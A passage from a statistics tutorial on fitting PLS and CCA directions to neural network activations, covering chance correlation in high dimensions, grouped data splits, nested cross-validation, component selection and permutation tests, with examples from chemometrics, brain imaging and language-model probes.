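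For two equally large classes, the formula implies a gap between the class means of 2√(*p*/*n*) within-class standard deviations.

| Samples *n* | Noise variables *p* | Least-squares R² | Correlation of first PLS score with random labels | Gap between classes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.98 | 9.1 |
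| 2,000 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.82 | 2.9 |
| 20,000 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.9 |

Real activations do not have equal variance in every direction. In general, an activation's squared length is about tr Σ, the sum of the variances, and the typical dot product of two unrelated activations is √(tr Σ²). The same argument then gives √(*d*/(*d* + *n*)), where

*d* = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

is the effective dimension. It equals *p* when all variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single direction has nearly all the variance. If one principal component holds a share *s* of the variance, *d* is at most 1/*s*².

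Massive activations can make the effective dimension *d* very small. With 97 per cent of the variance in one component, as Delisle and Tan found in Llama-3.1-8B, *d* is at most 1.06, and the first PLS score of 200 statements would have a correlation of only about 0.07 with random labels. But this applies only to the first component. If the other 4,095 coordinates share the remaining variance equally, deflation leaves an effective dimension of about 4,095, and the second component fits the random labels with a correlation of 0.98. Standardising the columns also raises *d*, because it removes the differences in variance that kept it small. Omitting the first token raises the upper bound on *d* to about 1,100 in the same model, because the leading component's share of the variance falls to 3 per cent.

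### Groups that separate by chance

Chemometricians can reproduce the first row of the table with any PLS software. Random data with 40 rows and 100 columns, divided into two arbitrary groups, almost always give a score plot in which the groups separate perfectly. Score plots usually show two components. With only one, the groups are 3.2 standard deviations apart and still overlap somewhat. If *g* = *n*/*p*, the share of label variance left unexplained is about *g*/(1 + *g*) after one component and *g*²/(1 + *g* + *g*²) after two, which is 29 and 10 per cent here. The second component therefore raises the correlation with the labels from 0.85 to 0.95 and the gap between the groups to nearly six standard deviations.

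Measured spectra behave the same way. In one example, 23 healthy volunteers were split arbitrarily into groups of 11 and 12, and the nuclear magnetic resonance spectra of their urine, with 382 channels each, separated clearly in a PLS score plot. Q², the share of label variance that a model predicts for samples left out of the fit, was −0.18, which is worse than predicting the mean for everyone. When the groups were men and women, the score plot also showed a separation, but Q² was 0.51. A reader could not tell from the two plots alone which grouping was real. The next section explains how to leave samples out properly.

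### How many samples a stable direction needs

Pure noise is the extreme case, and data usually contain some real association. Helmer and colleagues used the simulations mentioned in the previous section to measure how many samples it takes to recover the direction of such an association. They drew two sets of variables, *X* and *Y*, from a joint normal distribution. The variances of the principal components within each set fell off as a power law, as they do in many real datasets. They planted one association between the sets, with a chosen true correlation and randomly chosen weights. They then ran CCA and PLS on samples of different sizes and compared the estimates with the true values.

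With small samples, the estimated correlations were too high in the fitting data and too low, by a similar amount, in cross-validation. For CCA, the results depended mainly on the number of samples per feature, counting the variables in both *X* and *Y* as features. Helmer and colleagues required at least 90 per cent power to detect the association and at most 10 per cent error in its strength, weights, scores and loadings (the correlations of the original variables with the scores). At a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to meet these criteria, and PLS needed even more. Studies relating brain scans to behaviour typically have about five samples per feature.

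They also collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications on brain imaging and behaviour. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the published correlations with an R² of 0.83, although the studies used different people, measurements and scanners. Most results were compatible with true correlations from 0 to about 0.5. Selective reporting may have further inflated some of the published correlations. Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, came to a similar conclusion about 39 studies, including the work on depression subtypes discussed in a later section. Most of these studies were at risk of bias because they had few samples per feature, tested the association only on the data used to fit it, or both.

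One way to check a direction is to fit it on two separate samples and see whether the results agree. This works reasonably well for CCA, because Helmer and colleagues found almost no agreement between CCA weights fitted on different small samples, so the comparison reveals that they are unreliable. The check is less reliable for PLS, whose weights often agreed closely across samples even when they were far from the true weights, because they were biased towards the first principal component in every sample.

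In the formula for the PLS direction, the chance covariance between a random label and the scores along a direction is proportional to the standard deviation of those scores, so the noise in *c* lies mostly along the directions of greatest variance. If the labels are random and one coordinate has 97 per cent of the variance, that coordinate accounts on average for 97 per cent of the squared length of *c*. Two unrelated sets of random labels would then usually give nearly the same PLS direction, apart from its sign. One should check how closely two PLS directions align with the first principal component before treating their agreement as evidence.

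The same pattern appeared in real brain data. Helmer and colleagues reduced brain scans and behavioural measures to 100 principal components each. With about 950 people from the Human Connectome Project, CCA weights differed greatly between subsamples. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, the weights were stable and the in-sample and cross-validated correlations converged.

### A significant component that did not reproduce

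Even thousands of samples are not always enough, as Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024) show in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*. They related the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex to 11 scores from a checklist on which parents report behavioural problems. Their data covered 9,191 American children aged 9 to 11 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. This gave them 116 samples per feature, more than twice the number Helmer and colleagues found necessary in simulations with a true correlation of 0.3.

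The first component was significant in both CCA and PLS (*p* < 0.001). Nakua and colleagues then split the children into random halves 10,000 times, fitted each half separately and correlated the loadings. For the first component, these correlations did not differ reliably from zero. Social problems and the right superior temporal gyrus were prominent in CCA, while aggressive behaviour and the right pars triangularis were prominent in PLS.

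The result is less puzzling because the CCA correlation was only slightly above what chance would produce. When *n* is much larger than *p* and *q*, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated sets is about √(*p*/*n*) + √(*q*/*n*). For 68 regions, 11 scores and 9,191 children, that comes to 0.12, and the CCA correlation was 0.13. Chance values vary so little in a sample this large that a small excess can be significant, but it is little evidence of which variables are responsible. CCA did pass a weaker test, in which loadings from 80 per cent of the children predicted a nonzero association in the remaining 20 per cent. The data may therefore contain a small association whose direction the sample cannot determine, which gives some support to the prediction claim described in the first section but none to the identification claim.

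Scores on seven cognitive tests gave a much better result. The CCA correlation was 0.21, against a chance level of about 0.11. CCA and PLS found similar first components, and the loadings reproduced across halves. Since the children and scans were almost the same in both analyses, sample size cannot explain the difference. Whether a sample is large enough also depends on the strength of the association.

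### What this means for activations

The figure of 50 samples per feature applies to a true correlation of 0.3 in simulations with far fewer variables, so it does not imply that a 4,096-dimensional activation requires about 200,000 labelled statements. Many concepts are much more strongly associated with activations. Poulis and colleagues' truth probes were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the kind they were trained on, which a spurious direction could not achieve.

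Suppose a direction is estimated as the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. Suppose also that the activations have variance 1 in all 4,096 coordinates within each class, and that the population means of the two classes are two standard deviations apart. The best possible direction would classify 84 per cent of statements correctly. With 100 true and 100 false statements, sampling noise adds a random vector about nine standard deviations long to the difference between the population means. The estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the best one and classifies about 59 per cent of new statements correctly, even though the statements used to fit it form two widely separated clusters along it. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 would take about 17,500 statements.

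Such a direction predicts slightly better than chance, so it is not strictly spurious, but most of it is noise. Adding it to an activation would add the noise too. Unequal variances change these numbers, and finding a concept that lies along a few high-variance directions takes far fewer samples.

### Reducing the dimension first

Many analyses therefore start with PCA and fit the labels only to the first *k* components. The expected R² for random labels then falls to *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 5 per cent for ten components and 200 statements. PCA ignores the labels, so choosing the components this way does not reintroduce the overfitting, provided that *k* is not chosen by how well the labels fit.

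Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used this approach to study how pictures affect a model's judgements about words. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and images, to rate about 2,100 words for how concrete they are and how easily they evoke a mental image. The model received each word alone, with a blank or random-noise image, or with a retrieved photograph. They reduced the final-layer activations from each condition to ten principal components, then compared the conditions by CCA. Correlations with the no-image condition were high for the blank and noise images but much lower for the photographs, with the last few near zero.

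The reduction to ten components was necessary because each activation has 3,584 numbers, and CCA on the full activations would have found a perfect correlation between any two conditions. With ten components on each side, the largest chance correlation is only about 0.14, so chance does not explain the high values. But they describe only the ten directions with the most variance in each condition. A photograph could lower the correlations by making other directions more variable, even if all the information in the original ten could still be read from the full activation.

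PCA can also discard the concept itself. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, keeping only the first component would discard the better predictor. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the variance can do the same in a model with massive activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, gives 99 per cent as the usual threshold for one common variant of CCA. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found 99.9 per cent of the variance in the leading component, so a 99 per cent threshold would keep only that component.

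Helmer and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how many components to keep. Keeping fewer reduces the number of samples needed, but if this discards part of the association, the correlation falls and more samples are needed. In the Human Connectome data, a method that selected 68 brain and 32 behavioural components gave more stable weights and better cross-validated correlations than keeping 100 of each. In the UK Biobank, the CCA correlation stopped rising after 20 to 40 brain components. Helmer and colleagues advise against any fixed number, including the 100 in their own demonstration.

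### CCA between two networks

Researchers also use CCA to test whether two networks, or two layers of one network, represent inputs in the same way. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) describes the procedure. Both networks process the same inputs, each neuron's outputs form a column, and CCA finds weighted sums of one network's columns that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. CCA suits this comparison because invertible linear changes to either set of columns leave the canonical correlations unchanged, so the neurons of the two networks need not correspond one to one.

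Invariance to invertible linear maps also makes the comparison meaningless when there are too few inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same value for all full-rank sets of activations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. The columns of such a set span every possible pattern across the inputs, so an invertible linear map can turn one set into any other. Width also matters below that limit. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, notes that canonical correlations tend to rise as variables are added, so they cannot be used to rank analyses of different sizes.

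Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from random starting weights and used each similarity measure to match every layer to the most similar layer of another copy. A match was correct if both layers were in the same position, which would happen about one time in ten by guessing. Two versions of CCA were correct in 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of cases. SVCCA, which applies PCA before CCA, was correct in 9.9 to 15.1 per cent. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between inputs in one network with those in the other, was correct in 99.3 per cent. But in transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure did better than guessing.

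CKA avoids the theorem, because it is not invariant to every linear change, but it doesn't avoid chance similarity. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices with *p* and *q* columns. It can be rearranged as

√(*p*/(*p* + *n* + 1)) × √(*q*/(*q* + *n* + 1)),

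so each side contributes almost exactly the factor derived above for the first PLS score. Two unrelated sets of equal-variance noise with 4,096 columns and 1,000 inputs would have a CKA of about 0.80. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with human brain recordings and found that ordinary CKA was almost as high after they shuffled the brain responses, so that responses no longer matched the images. A debiased version fell to zero for shuffled and random data, and stayed slightly positive for correctly matched functional MRI scans.

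*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that CCA and CKA instead underestimate the similarity of the full populations when an experiment records too few neurons. This matters for comparisons with brains, where experiments reach only a small fraction of the cells, but less for language models, where researchers can usually record every coordinate of the activations.

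Chance similarity has affected at least one prominent claim about large models, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more alike as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Wider models have higher chance similarity, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Before correction, CKA with the vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by shuffling which caption went with which image. The correlation then fell to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure, based on whether the two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours, has a much lower chance level that does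 not depend on width. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after correction.

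## Splitting the data and choosing the number of components

A supervised projection nearly always fits the activations it was computed from, so it has to be scored on different activations. Splitting the data comes first because a mistake there affects every number computed afterwards.

### Decide what has to stay together

Most software splits rows into training and test sets at random, which is fine for independent rows, but rows of activations are seldom independent. A truth dataset often has a true and a false version of the same sentence, and a dataset of birth years may ask several questions about one person. Prompts built from one template share nearly all their words, and tokens from one text share their context. Related rows should all go in the same set, just as chemists keep repeated measurements of one sample together.

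Suppose someone labels 100 cities by coin toss and writes two prompts about each. The activations have 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, and half of that variance depends on the city and half on the prompt. A random split puts 160 prompts in training and 40 in the test set, so about 80 per cent of the test prompts have a partner in training with the same label. The dot product between partners is about 2,048, while the other training prompts add noise with a standard deviation of about 960. The first PLS direction therefore classifies about 98 per cent of the partnered test prompts correctly and 50 per cent of the rest. Overall accuracy is about 89 per cent even though the labels are random, whereas splitting by city, which keeps both prompts about a city in the same set, gives 50 per cent.

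If the two prompts about a city always have opposite labels, as with true and false versions of a sentence, the leak lowers accuracy instead of raising it. Accuracy falls to about 10 per cent because each test prompt resembles a training prompt with the opposite label.

Both errors occur in practice. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for a linear probe, but its test rows came from the same pairs of replies as its training rows. With whole pairs held out, accuracy was 61.5 per cent. The leak may have inflated accuracy by more than this 23-point drop, because Kirin also changed the method for shortening long conversations, which by itself raised the corrected score by four to five points. A second probe, which judged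 each reply separately, originally scored only 21.75 per cent, and Kirin took this as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. After the correction it scored 54.9 per cent, and Kirin withdrew that evidence.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same pattern with pairs of prompts in which a passage either agreed with or contradicted the model's memory. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 24 per cent when the split separated the prompts in a pair and 56 per cent when it kept them together. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before looking for a reversed concept.

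The size of the leak varies. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), when the data were split by reasoning trace, 97.6 per cent of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. Splitting by problem instead reduced one effect from 0.085 to 0.037. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares splits on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural network used as a probe scored 0.904 with an ordinary split and 0.765 when all questions about a scientist were kept on the same side of the split, although the two figures are also averaged over different numbers of test folds. The score of another detection method on the same model fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), results from the two kinds of split agreed to within 0.003 AUROC in all five models. The size of a leak is hard to guess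 in advance, but running both splits takes little extra work.

The right grouping also depends on the claim. Holding out cities shows whether a direction works for new cities in familiar sentences, and holding out templates shows whether it works for new wording. To test both at once, every test row needs a new city and a new template. Holding out 20 per cent of each leaves 4 per cent of the rows for testing and 64 per cent for training, and the remaining 32 per cent must be discarded.

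The column means, the scaling, any selection of coordinates and anything else estimated from the data should use only the training rows. Camacho simulated 20 samples with 1,000 variables unrelated to the label. Selecting the most promising variables on all 20 samples before cross-validating made the model look fairly predictive, but the apparent prediction disappeared when the variables were selected inside the cross-validation. Centring and PCA leak less because they ignore the labels, but there is no reason to fit them on the test rows either.

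### Measure the prediction error

For each left-out row *i*, let *ŷ*ᵢ be the prediction of a model whose fit did not include that row. The prediction error sum of squares is

PRESS = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²,

and Q² compares it with the spread of the labels around their mean:

Q² = 1 − PRESS / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)².

Suppose four left-out statements have labels 1, 1, 0 and 0 and predictions 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. PRESS is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the labels' sum of squares around their mean is 1, so Q² is 1 − 0.30/1 = 0.70.

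A curve of PRESS against the number of components should start at zero components, where the model predicts the mean of the training labels for every row. Camacho shows why with an example of 20 samples and ten variables unrelated to the label. The zero-component model had the lowest error, but without it the curve had a minimum at two components, which looked like a finding. Q² already compares the model with predicting the mean, but only approximately. If each row is left out in turn, predicting the mean of the others gives a Q² of 1 − (*n*/(*n* − 1))², which is −0.11 for 20 rows. So in a small sample, a model with a slightly negative Q² can be no worse than one with no components.

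### Keep choosing and scoring apart

Single cross-validation divides the groups into folds, often five or ten. For each fold, PLS is fitted on the other folds with one component, two components and so on, and each fit predicts the fold left out. Once every fold has been left out, each component count has a Q², and the count with the highest Q² is chosen.

Choosing the number of components with the highest Q² is reasonable, but that Q² tends to overestimate performance on new data. Each Q² depends partly on chance, and the highest is likely to be one that chance raised on these particular rows. Searching over layers, token positions or penalties increases the overestimate. For example, the accuracy of a worthless probe on 200 statements varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of 32 independent worthless probes would score about 57 per cent on average.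 The layers of a network are correlated, so choosing the best layer inflates accuracy by less than this, but still inflates it.

Chemometricians measured the bias on the urine spectra of 23 men and women described in the previous section. They shuffled the sex labels 2,000 times, which leaves nothing to learn, so an honest procedure should misclassify 11.5 people on average. Predicting the same people used in the fit gave 1.5 errors, and single cross-validation gave 10.0. Nested cross-validation, also called double cross-validation, gave 11.5. It works as follows:

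1. Set aside one outer fold of groups.
2. Run single cross-validation on the remaining groups and choose the component count, along with the layer, the penalty and anything else that is open.
3. Refit on all the remaining groups with those choices.
4. Predict the outer fold once and store the predictions.
5. Repeat until every group has been in the outer fold once, then compute Q² from the stored predictions.

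*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this scheme on language models. It trains probes to predict whether the code a model is about to write will pass, and selects the layer and penalty strength separately within each outer training fold. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.881.

The inner loop may select different numbers of components in different outer folds, so the nested cross-validation score evaluates the whole procedure, not any one direction. For prediction alone, one can keep all the fitted models and average their outputs. To get a single direction for interpretation or steering, one has to rerun the inner loop on all the data and refit with the number of components it selects. If the inner loop selected two components in some outer folds and nine in others, the data do not determine the number, and any interpretation that depends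 on it is unreliable.

Nested cross-validation also doesn't show whether the chosen layer suits a different task. Yen trained the probe on conflicts between passage and memory, then tested it on cases where the model silently corrected an altered year while summarising a biography as a list of claims. Layer 20 was more accurate than layer 28 on properly grouped training data (0.88 against 0.82), but its AUROC for distinguishing corrected from copied years on the new task was only 0.63, against 0.98 for layer 28. Even the 0.98 should be read with caution, because 95 per cent of random directions scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91 on this comparison.

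### Leave-one-out and other schemes

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one row at a time, is popular with small datasets because it leaves the most data for training. It did badly in simulations in which chemometricians gave random class labels to random data, chose the number of components with the best cross-validated accuracy, and reported that same accuracy. The true accuracy was 50 per cent. With 50 samples, the accuracy from four-fold cross-validation averaged up to 67 per cent, or 70 per cent when the variables were strongly correlated. With 18 samples, individual runs sometimes exceeded 90 per cent.

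The bias was largest when the number of variables was one less than the number of training samples, and it shrank again with many more variables. Leave-one-out had the largest total error, counting both bias and variability, followed by four-fold cross-validation. Repeated random splits did better. The bootstrap, which draws training sets with replacement and tests on the samples not drawn, did best, with a bias of at most three points. The ranking was the same in data on 70 genes from breast cancer patients, where the methods were checked against patients kept out of the whole analysis.

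Repeated splitting probably helps because a given number of components can score well on one split by chance, and averaging over many splits reduces this effect. For the same reason, the bias from choosing the number of components should be small with thousands of independent statements. But 5,000 prompts built from 40 templates may be closer to 40 independent samples than to 5,000. With activations, leave-one-out also keeps rows related to the held-out row in the training set, unless whole groups are left out.

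### Which score should choose the count

When the labels are classes, Q² penalises predictions that overshoot the correct label. In the example with four statements, suppose the first prediction is 2.0 instead of 0.8. All four predictions are still on the correct side of 0.5 and the AUROC is still 1, but PRESS rises to 1.26 and Q² falls to −0.26. Discriminant Q², a variant that ignores errors beyond the correct label, would be 0.74.

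Chemometricians compared these scores by adding effects of known size to real measurements. They added changes observed in a diet study to measurements of 101 lipids in 96 blood samples, and the simulated signal of a pesticide to sets of 60 nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. They used each score both to choose the number of components and to judge the result in nested cross-validation, and recorded the smallest effect that was statistically significant.

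| Score | Smallest effect detected in lipid data (1 = the real diet effect) | Smallest effect detected in spectra (1 = average pesticide level in blood) | Components usually chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 1 | 40 | 1–3 |
| Discriminant Q² | 0.85 | 35 | 1–3 |
| Number of misclassifications | 0.55 | 20 | 4–6 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 20 | 4–6 |

Misclassification counts and AUROC detected effects about half as large as those Q² detected. Selecting by these metrics gave models with more components, because extra components spread the predictions out, which separates the classes better but also produces more overshoot. When the effect was too small to detect, the larger models' predictions varied more from one split to the next. The search stopped at six components, so the upper end of the range partly reflects that limit.

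For two-class concepts such as truth, AUROC or the misclassification count is usually a better choice than Q², which suits numerical labels such as birth years. Rare classes are an exception. Camacho applied a simulated classifier to ten test sets of 1,000 cases. When 30 per cent of the cases were positive, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but with 1 per cent positive it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. The misclassification count was steadier but misleading, because labelling every case negative produced fewer errors than the classifier did. If deceptive answers make up 1 per cent of a dataset, the score should weight the two kinds of error by how much harm each would do in use.

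### The one-standard-error rule

Held-out performance often rises steeply as components are added and then levels off, so the number of components with the best score can change with the split. Under the one-standard-error rule, the analyst chooses the smallest number of components whose average score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose the average Q² over the folds for one to five components is 0.31, 0.45, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, and the standard error of the best score is 0.03. The threshold is then 0.47, so the analyst chooses three components instead of five.

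The standard error is the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. This is approximate because the training sets overlap, so the fold scores are not independent. The one-standard-error rule is designed to favour smaller models. In nested cross-validation, it belongs in the inner loop, like any other method of choosing the number of components.

### The count is not a number of concepts

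A three-component model does not show that the network represents a concept along three dimensions, because PLS can need several components to reach a single direction. As given earlier, the first *k* PLS directions span the same space as *c*, Σ*c*, …, Σ^(*k*−1)*c*. Up to scale, these vectors are *X*ᵀ*y* and its repeated products with *X*ᵀ*X*. One component is enough to reach the least-squares direction Σ⁻¹*c* only if *c* and Σ*c* are parallel.

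Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give a small example. Two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the label is the first input plus noise. Only one direction matters, (1, 0), but the covariances with the label are *c* = (1, 0.5), because the second input shares some of the first one's variation. The next vector is Σ*c* = (1.25, 1), which is not parallel to *c*. The true direction is a mixture of the two,

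(1, 0) = (8/3)*c* − (4/3)Σ*c*,

so PLS needs two components to find one direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, unequal variances had the same effect without any correlation.

If principal component *i* of the activations has variance λᵢ and covariance *c*ᵢ with the label, least squares gives it the weight *c*ᵢ/λᵢ. PLS with *k* components can only give it *c*ᵢ times a polynomial in λᵢ of degree *k* − 1. PLS therefore needs as many components as a polynomial needs terms to match 1/λ at all the variances that matter. A constant is enough when the variances are all equal, while two distinct variances, such as 1.5 and 0.5 in the example, require a straight line and therefore two components. A massive activation adds a variance far from all the others, and PLS may use a component to fit it even if it has almost nothing to do with the concept. Standardising the columns changes the variances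 and can therefore change the number of components needed, even though the concept and the network stay the same.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki confirmed this in simulations with 4,000 samples and 300 inputs, in which the label depended on one planted direction. With independent inputs, the one-standard-error rule usually chose two components. With GloVe word vectors, whose coordinates are correlated, it usually chose six. Six was the right choice for prediction, since models with fewer components did worse on held-out data. Even independent inputs needed a second component, presumably because their correlations in a finite sample are not exactly zero.

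The count can also exceed one for the opposite reason, without revealing the directions that went into the label. In a test with three planted directions, the PLS subspace closely matched only one direction in the planted space, with a cosine of 0.91 to 0.98 at the strongest signal. The others had cosines of about 0.1 or less. A single label contains only the weighted sum of the three directions, so no number of components can separate them.

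Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used GloVe vectors to predict valence, meaning how pleasant people find a word, for about 13,000 English words rated in a study by Warriner and colleagues. As components were added, the held-out R² rose from 0.601 to 0.619 to 0.625, which they describe as flat after two components. Rules that favour small models stop at two. But the third and fourth components both passed a significance test, with *p*-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹, and a stricter test kept all five components they tried.

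These results are compatible because a test on so many words can detect a very small improvement, while a selection rule adds a component only if the improvement is large enough to justify it. The later components mostly correct the weights that the first one gave to correlated inputs, so neither result implies that pleasantness has two, four or five dimensions. The next section covers significance tests for components.

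### What to report

A reader needs the whole curve of scores against the number of components, from zero to well past the chosen count, because a single score doesn't show whether the choice was clear. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing the count, the grouping of the rows, and the range of layers to search before anyone sees the curve. Otherwise, choosing the rule becomes another search that the nested loop doesn't cover. A later section covers such curves for birth years.

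Results averaged over repeated splits should be reported with their spread. Camacho compared four versions of PLS on one simulated dataset of 20 samples, repeating nested cross-validation ten times with different splits. Ordinary PLS came last in the first two repetitions and first in the ninth, so a single run could have produced any of several rankings.

In *Dissimilarity based Partial Least Squares (DPLS) for genomic prediction from SNPs*, Singh, Engel and colleagues (2016) predicted the resistance of 242 tomato lines to bacterial wilt from genetic markers, using eight measures of genetic distance. They repeated ten-fold nested cross-validation 50 times and obtained Q² values from 0.59 to 0.64, with standard errors of about 0.005. These standard errors measure how much the result depends on the split. They are much less informative about how well the model would do on new tomato lines,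 because all 50 repetitions reuse the same 242 lines. The same limit applies to prompts, so studies should report the number of independent groups alongside the number of rows.

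## Shuffling the labels to build a null

A probe that classifies 58 per cent of held-out statements correctly may have detected a weak concept, or the score may be due to chance. How high a score chance can produce depends on the number of independent groups, how the coordinates correlate, and how many layers, penalties and component counts the researcher tried. No formula covers all of these factors, so a permutation test measures their combined effect by repeating the same analysis many times with labels shuffled so that they have no connection to the activations.

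### The procedure

1. Run the complete analysis on the real labels and record the held-out statistic, such as the AUROC or Q².
2. Shuffle the labels among the rows, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Repeat every step that uses the labels (selecting variables, choosing the layer, choosing the number of components, fitting) and record the held-out statistic again.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 *B* times, for example 999 times. The recorded values form the permutation null.
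5. Count the shuffled runs that scored at least as high as the real one. If there are *b* of them, *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real one, *p* is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If labels and activations are unrelated, the real run is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 runs, where *B* is the number of shuffles, so *p* is 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any sample size and any distribution of activations. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so 99 shuffles cannot give a value below 0.01.

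The network has to process the inputs only once, because shuffling the labels does not change the activations. Steps that do not use the labels, such as PCA, do not have to be repeated for each shuffle either. The remaining steps can still take a lot of computation. Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 32 layers requires at least 800 PLS fits, so 999 shuffles require about 800,000.

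Selecting the variables or the layer once, on the real labels, and shuffling only for the final fit saves time, but it gives the real run the benefit of a search that the shuffled runs never had. To avoid this in chemometrics, Kuligowski, Pérez Guaita and colleagues (2013) proposed a permutation test that repeats the variable selection for every shuffle.

The statistic should come from held-out rows. An in-sample statistic also gives a valid *p*, but it is often uninformative. When there are more coordinates than statements, least squares fits the shuffled labels perfectly, just as it fits the real ones, so *p* is 1 no matter how strong the concept is.

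### The depression biotypes

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported that depression comes in four "biotypes" with different patterns of brain connectivity. They scanned 220 patients at rest and computed about 35,000 correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions. They kept the 178 that correlated most strongly with the patients' symptoms and ran CCA between these and 17 symptom ratings. The first two canonical correlations were 0.95 and 0.91. Clustering the patients by their scores on the two brain canonical variates gave the four biotypes, which also predicted who responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

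In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated this pipeline on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. From 37,675 connectivity features, they selected the 150 that correlated best with any of 17 symptoms, then ran CCA. They tested the result with the standard formula, with 1,999 shuffles that each reran the whole pipeline, including the selection, and with ten-fold cross-validation.

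| Result | First pair of scores | Second pair of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation in the fitting data | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| *p* from the standard formula | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| *p* from shuffling the whole pipeline | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Average correlation in held-out patients | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Noise would produce a correlation of 0.99 here. The earlier approximation for the largest chance correlation is accurate only when there are far more samples than variables. The general form is √(*u*(1 − *v*)) + √(*v*(1 − *u*)), where *u* and *v* are the numbers of variables on each side divided by *n* − 1. With *u* = 150/186 and *v* = 17/186, it gives 0.99, even without any selection.

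The standard formula accounts for the number of variables, but it assumes that the 150 features were fixed in advance. Dinga and colleagues had picked them from 37,675 by their correlation with the same symptoms. The apparent significance disappears when each null run shuffles the symptom scores and repeats the whole pipeline, including this selection.

Dinga and colleagues also found no significant evidence for the clusters. Clustering algorithms return clusters from any data, so they drew samples from a single Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters, and processed them in the same way. The best solution in their own data had three clusters, but two measures of how distinct these were did not differ significantly from the Gaussian samples (*p* = 0.45 and 0.19). When they left out a single patient and repeated the selection and CCA, the loadings changed dramatically. Drysdale and colleagues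 had checked the stability of their clusters only by resampling after the selection and CCA, so their check could not detect the instability of those two steps.

Dinga and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a direct replication. Many of their patients had mild symptoms or none at the time of the scan, whereas Drysdale and colleagues had studied active, treatment-resistant depression. The questionnaire and the processing of the scans also differed. The original study also had indirect evidence from 92 further patients. A classifier assigned them to biotypes from brain connectivity alone, and their symptoms resembled those of the original patients with the same biotype. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. They add that continuous scores related to symptoms could be useful even if the four biotypes do not exist.

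The permutation result shows that the pipeline returns correlations near 1, with tiny *p*-values, when there may be no association to find, so those numbers could not support the original claim. It does not show that the original data lacked an association. The number of subtypes remains unsettled. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) reports three, found with a different method in two datasets, and cites another study that found two.

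An interpretability study runs the same risk if it ranks thousands of neurons or autoencoder features by their correlation with a label, keeps the top 150 and tests only the final fit.

### Which shuffles are fair

A permutation test assumes that if the concept were unrelated to the activations, every shuffled arrangement of the labels would be as likely as the real one. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails for grouped rows, and the remedy depends on whether the label varies within a group.

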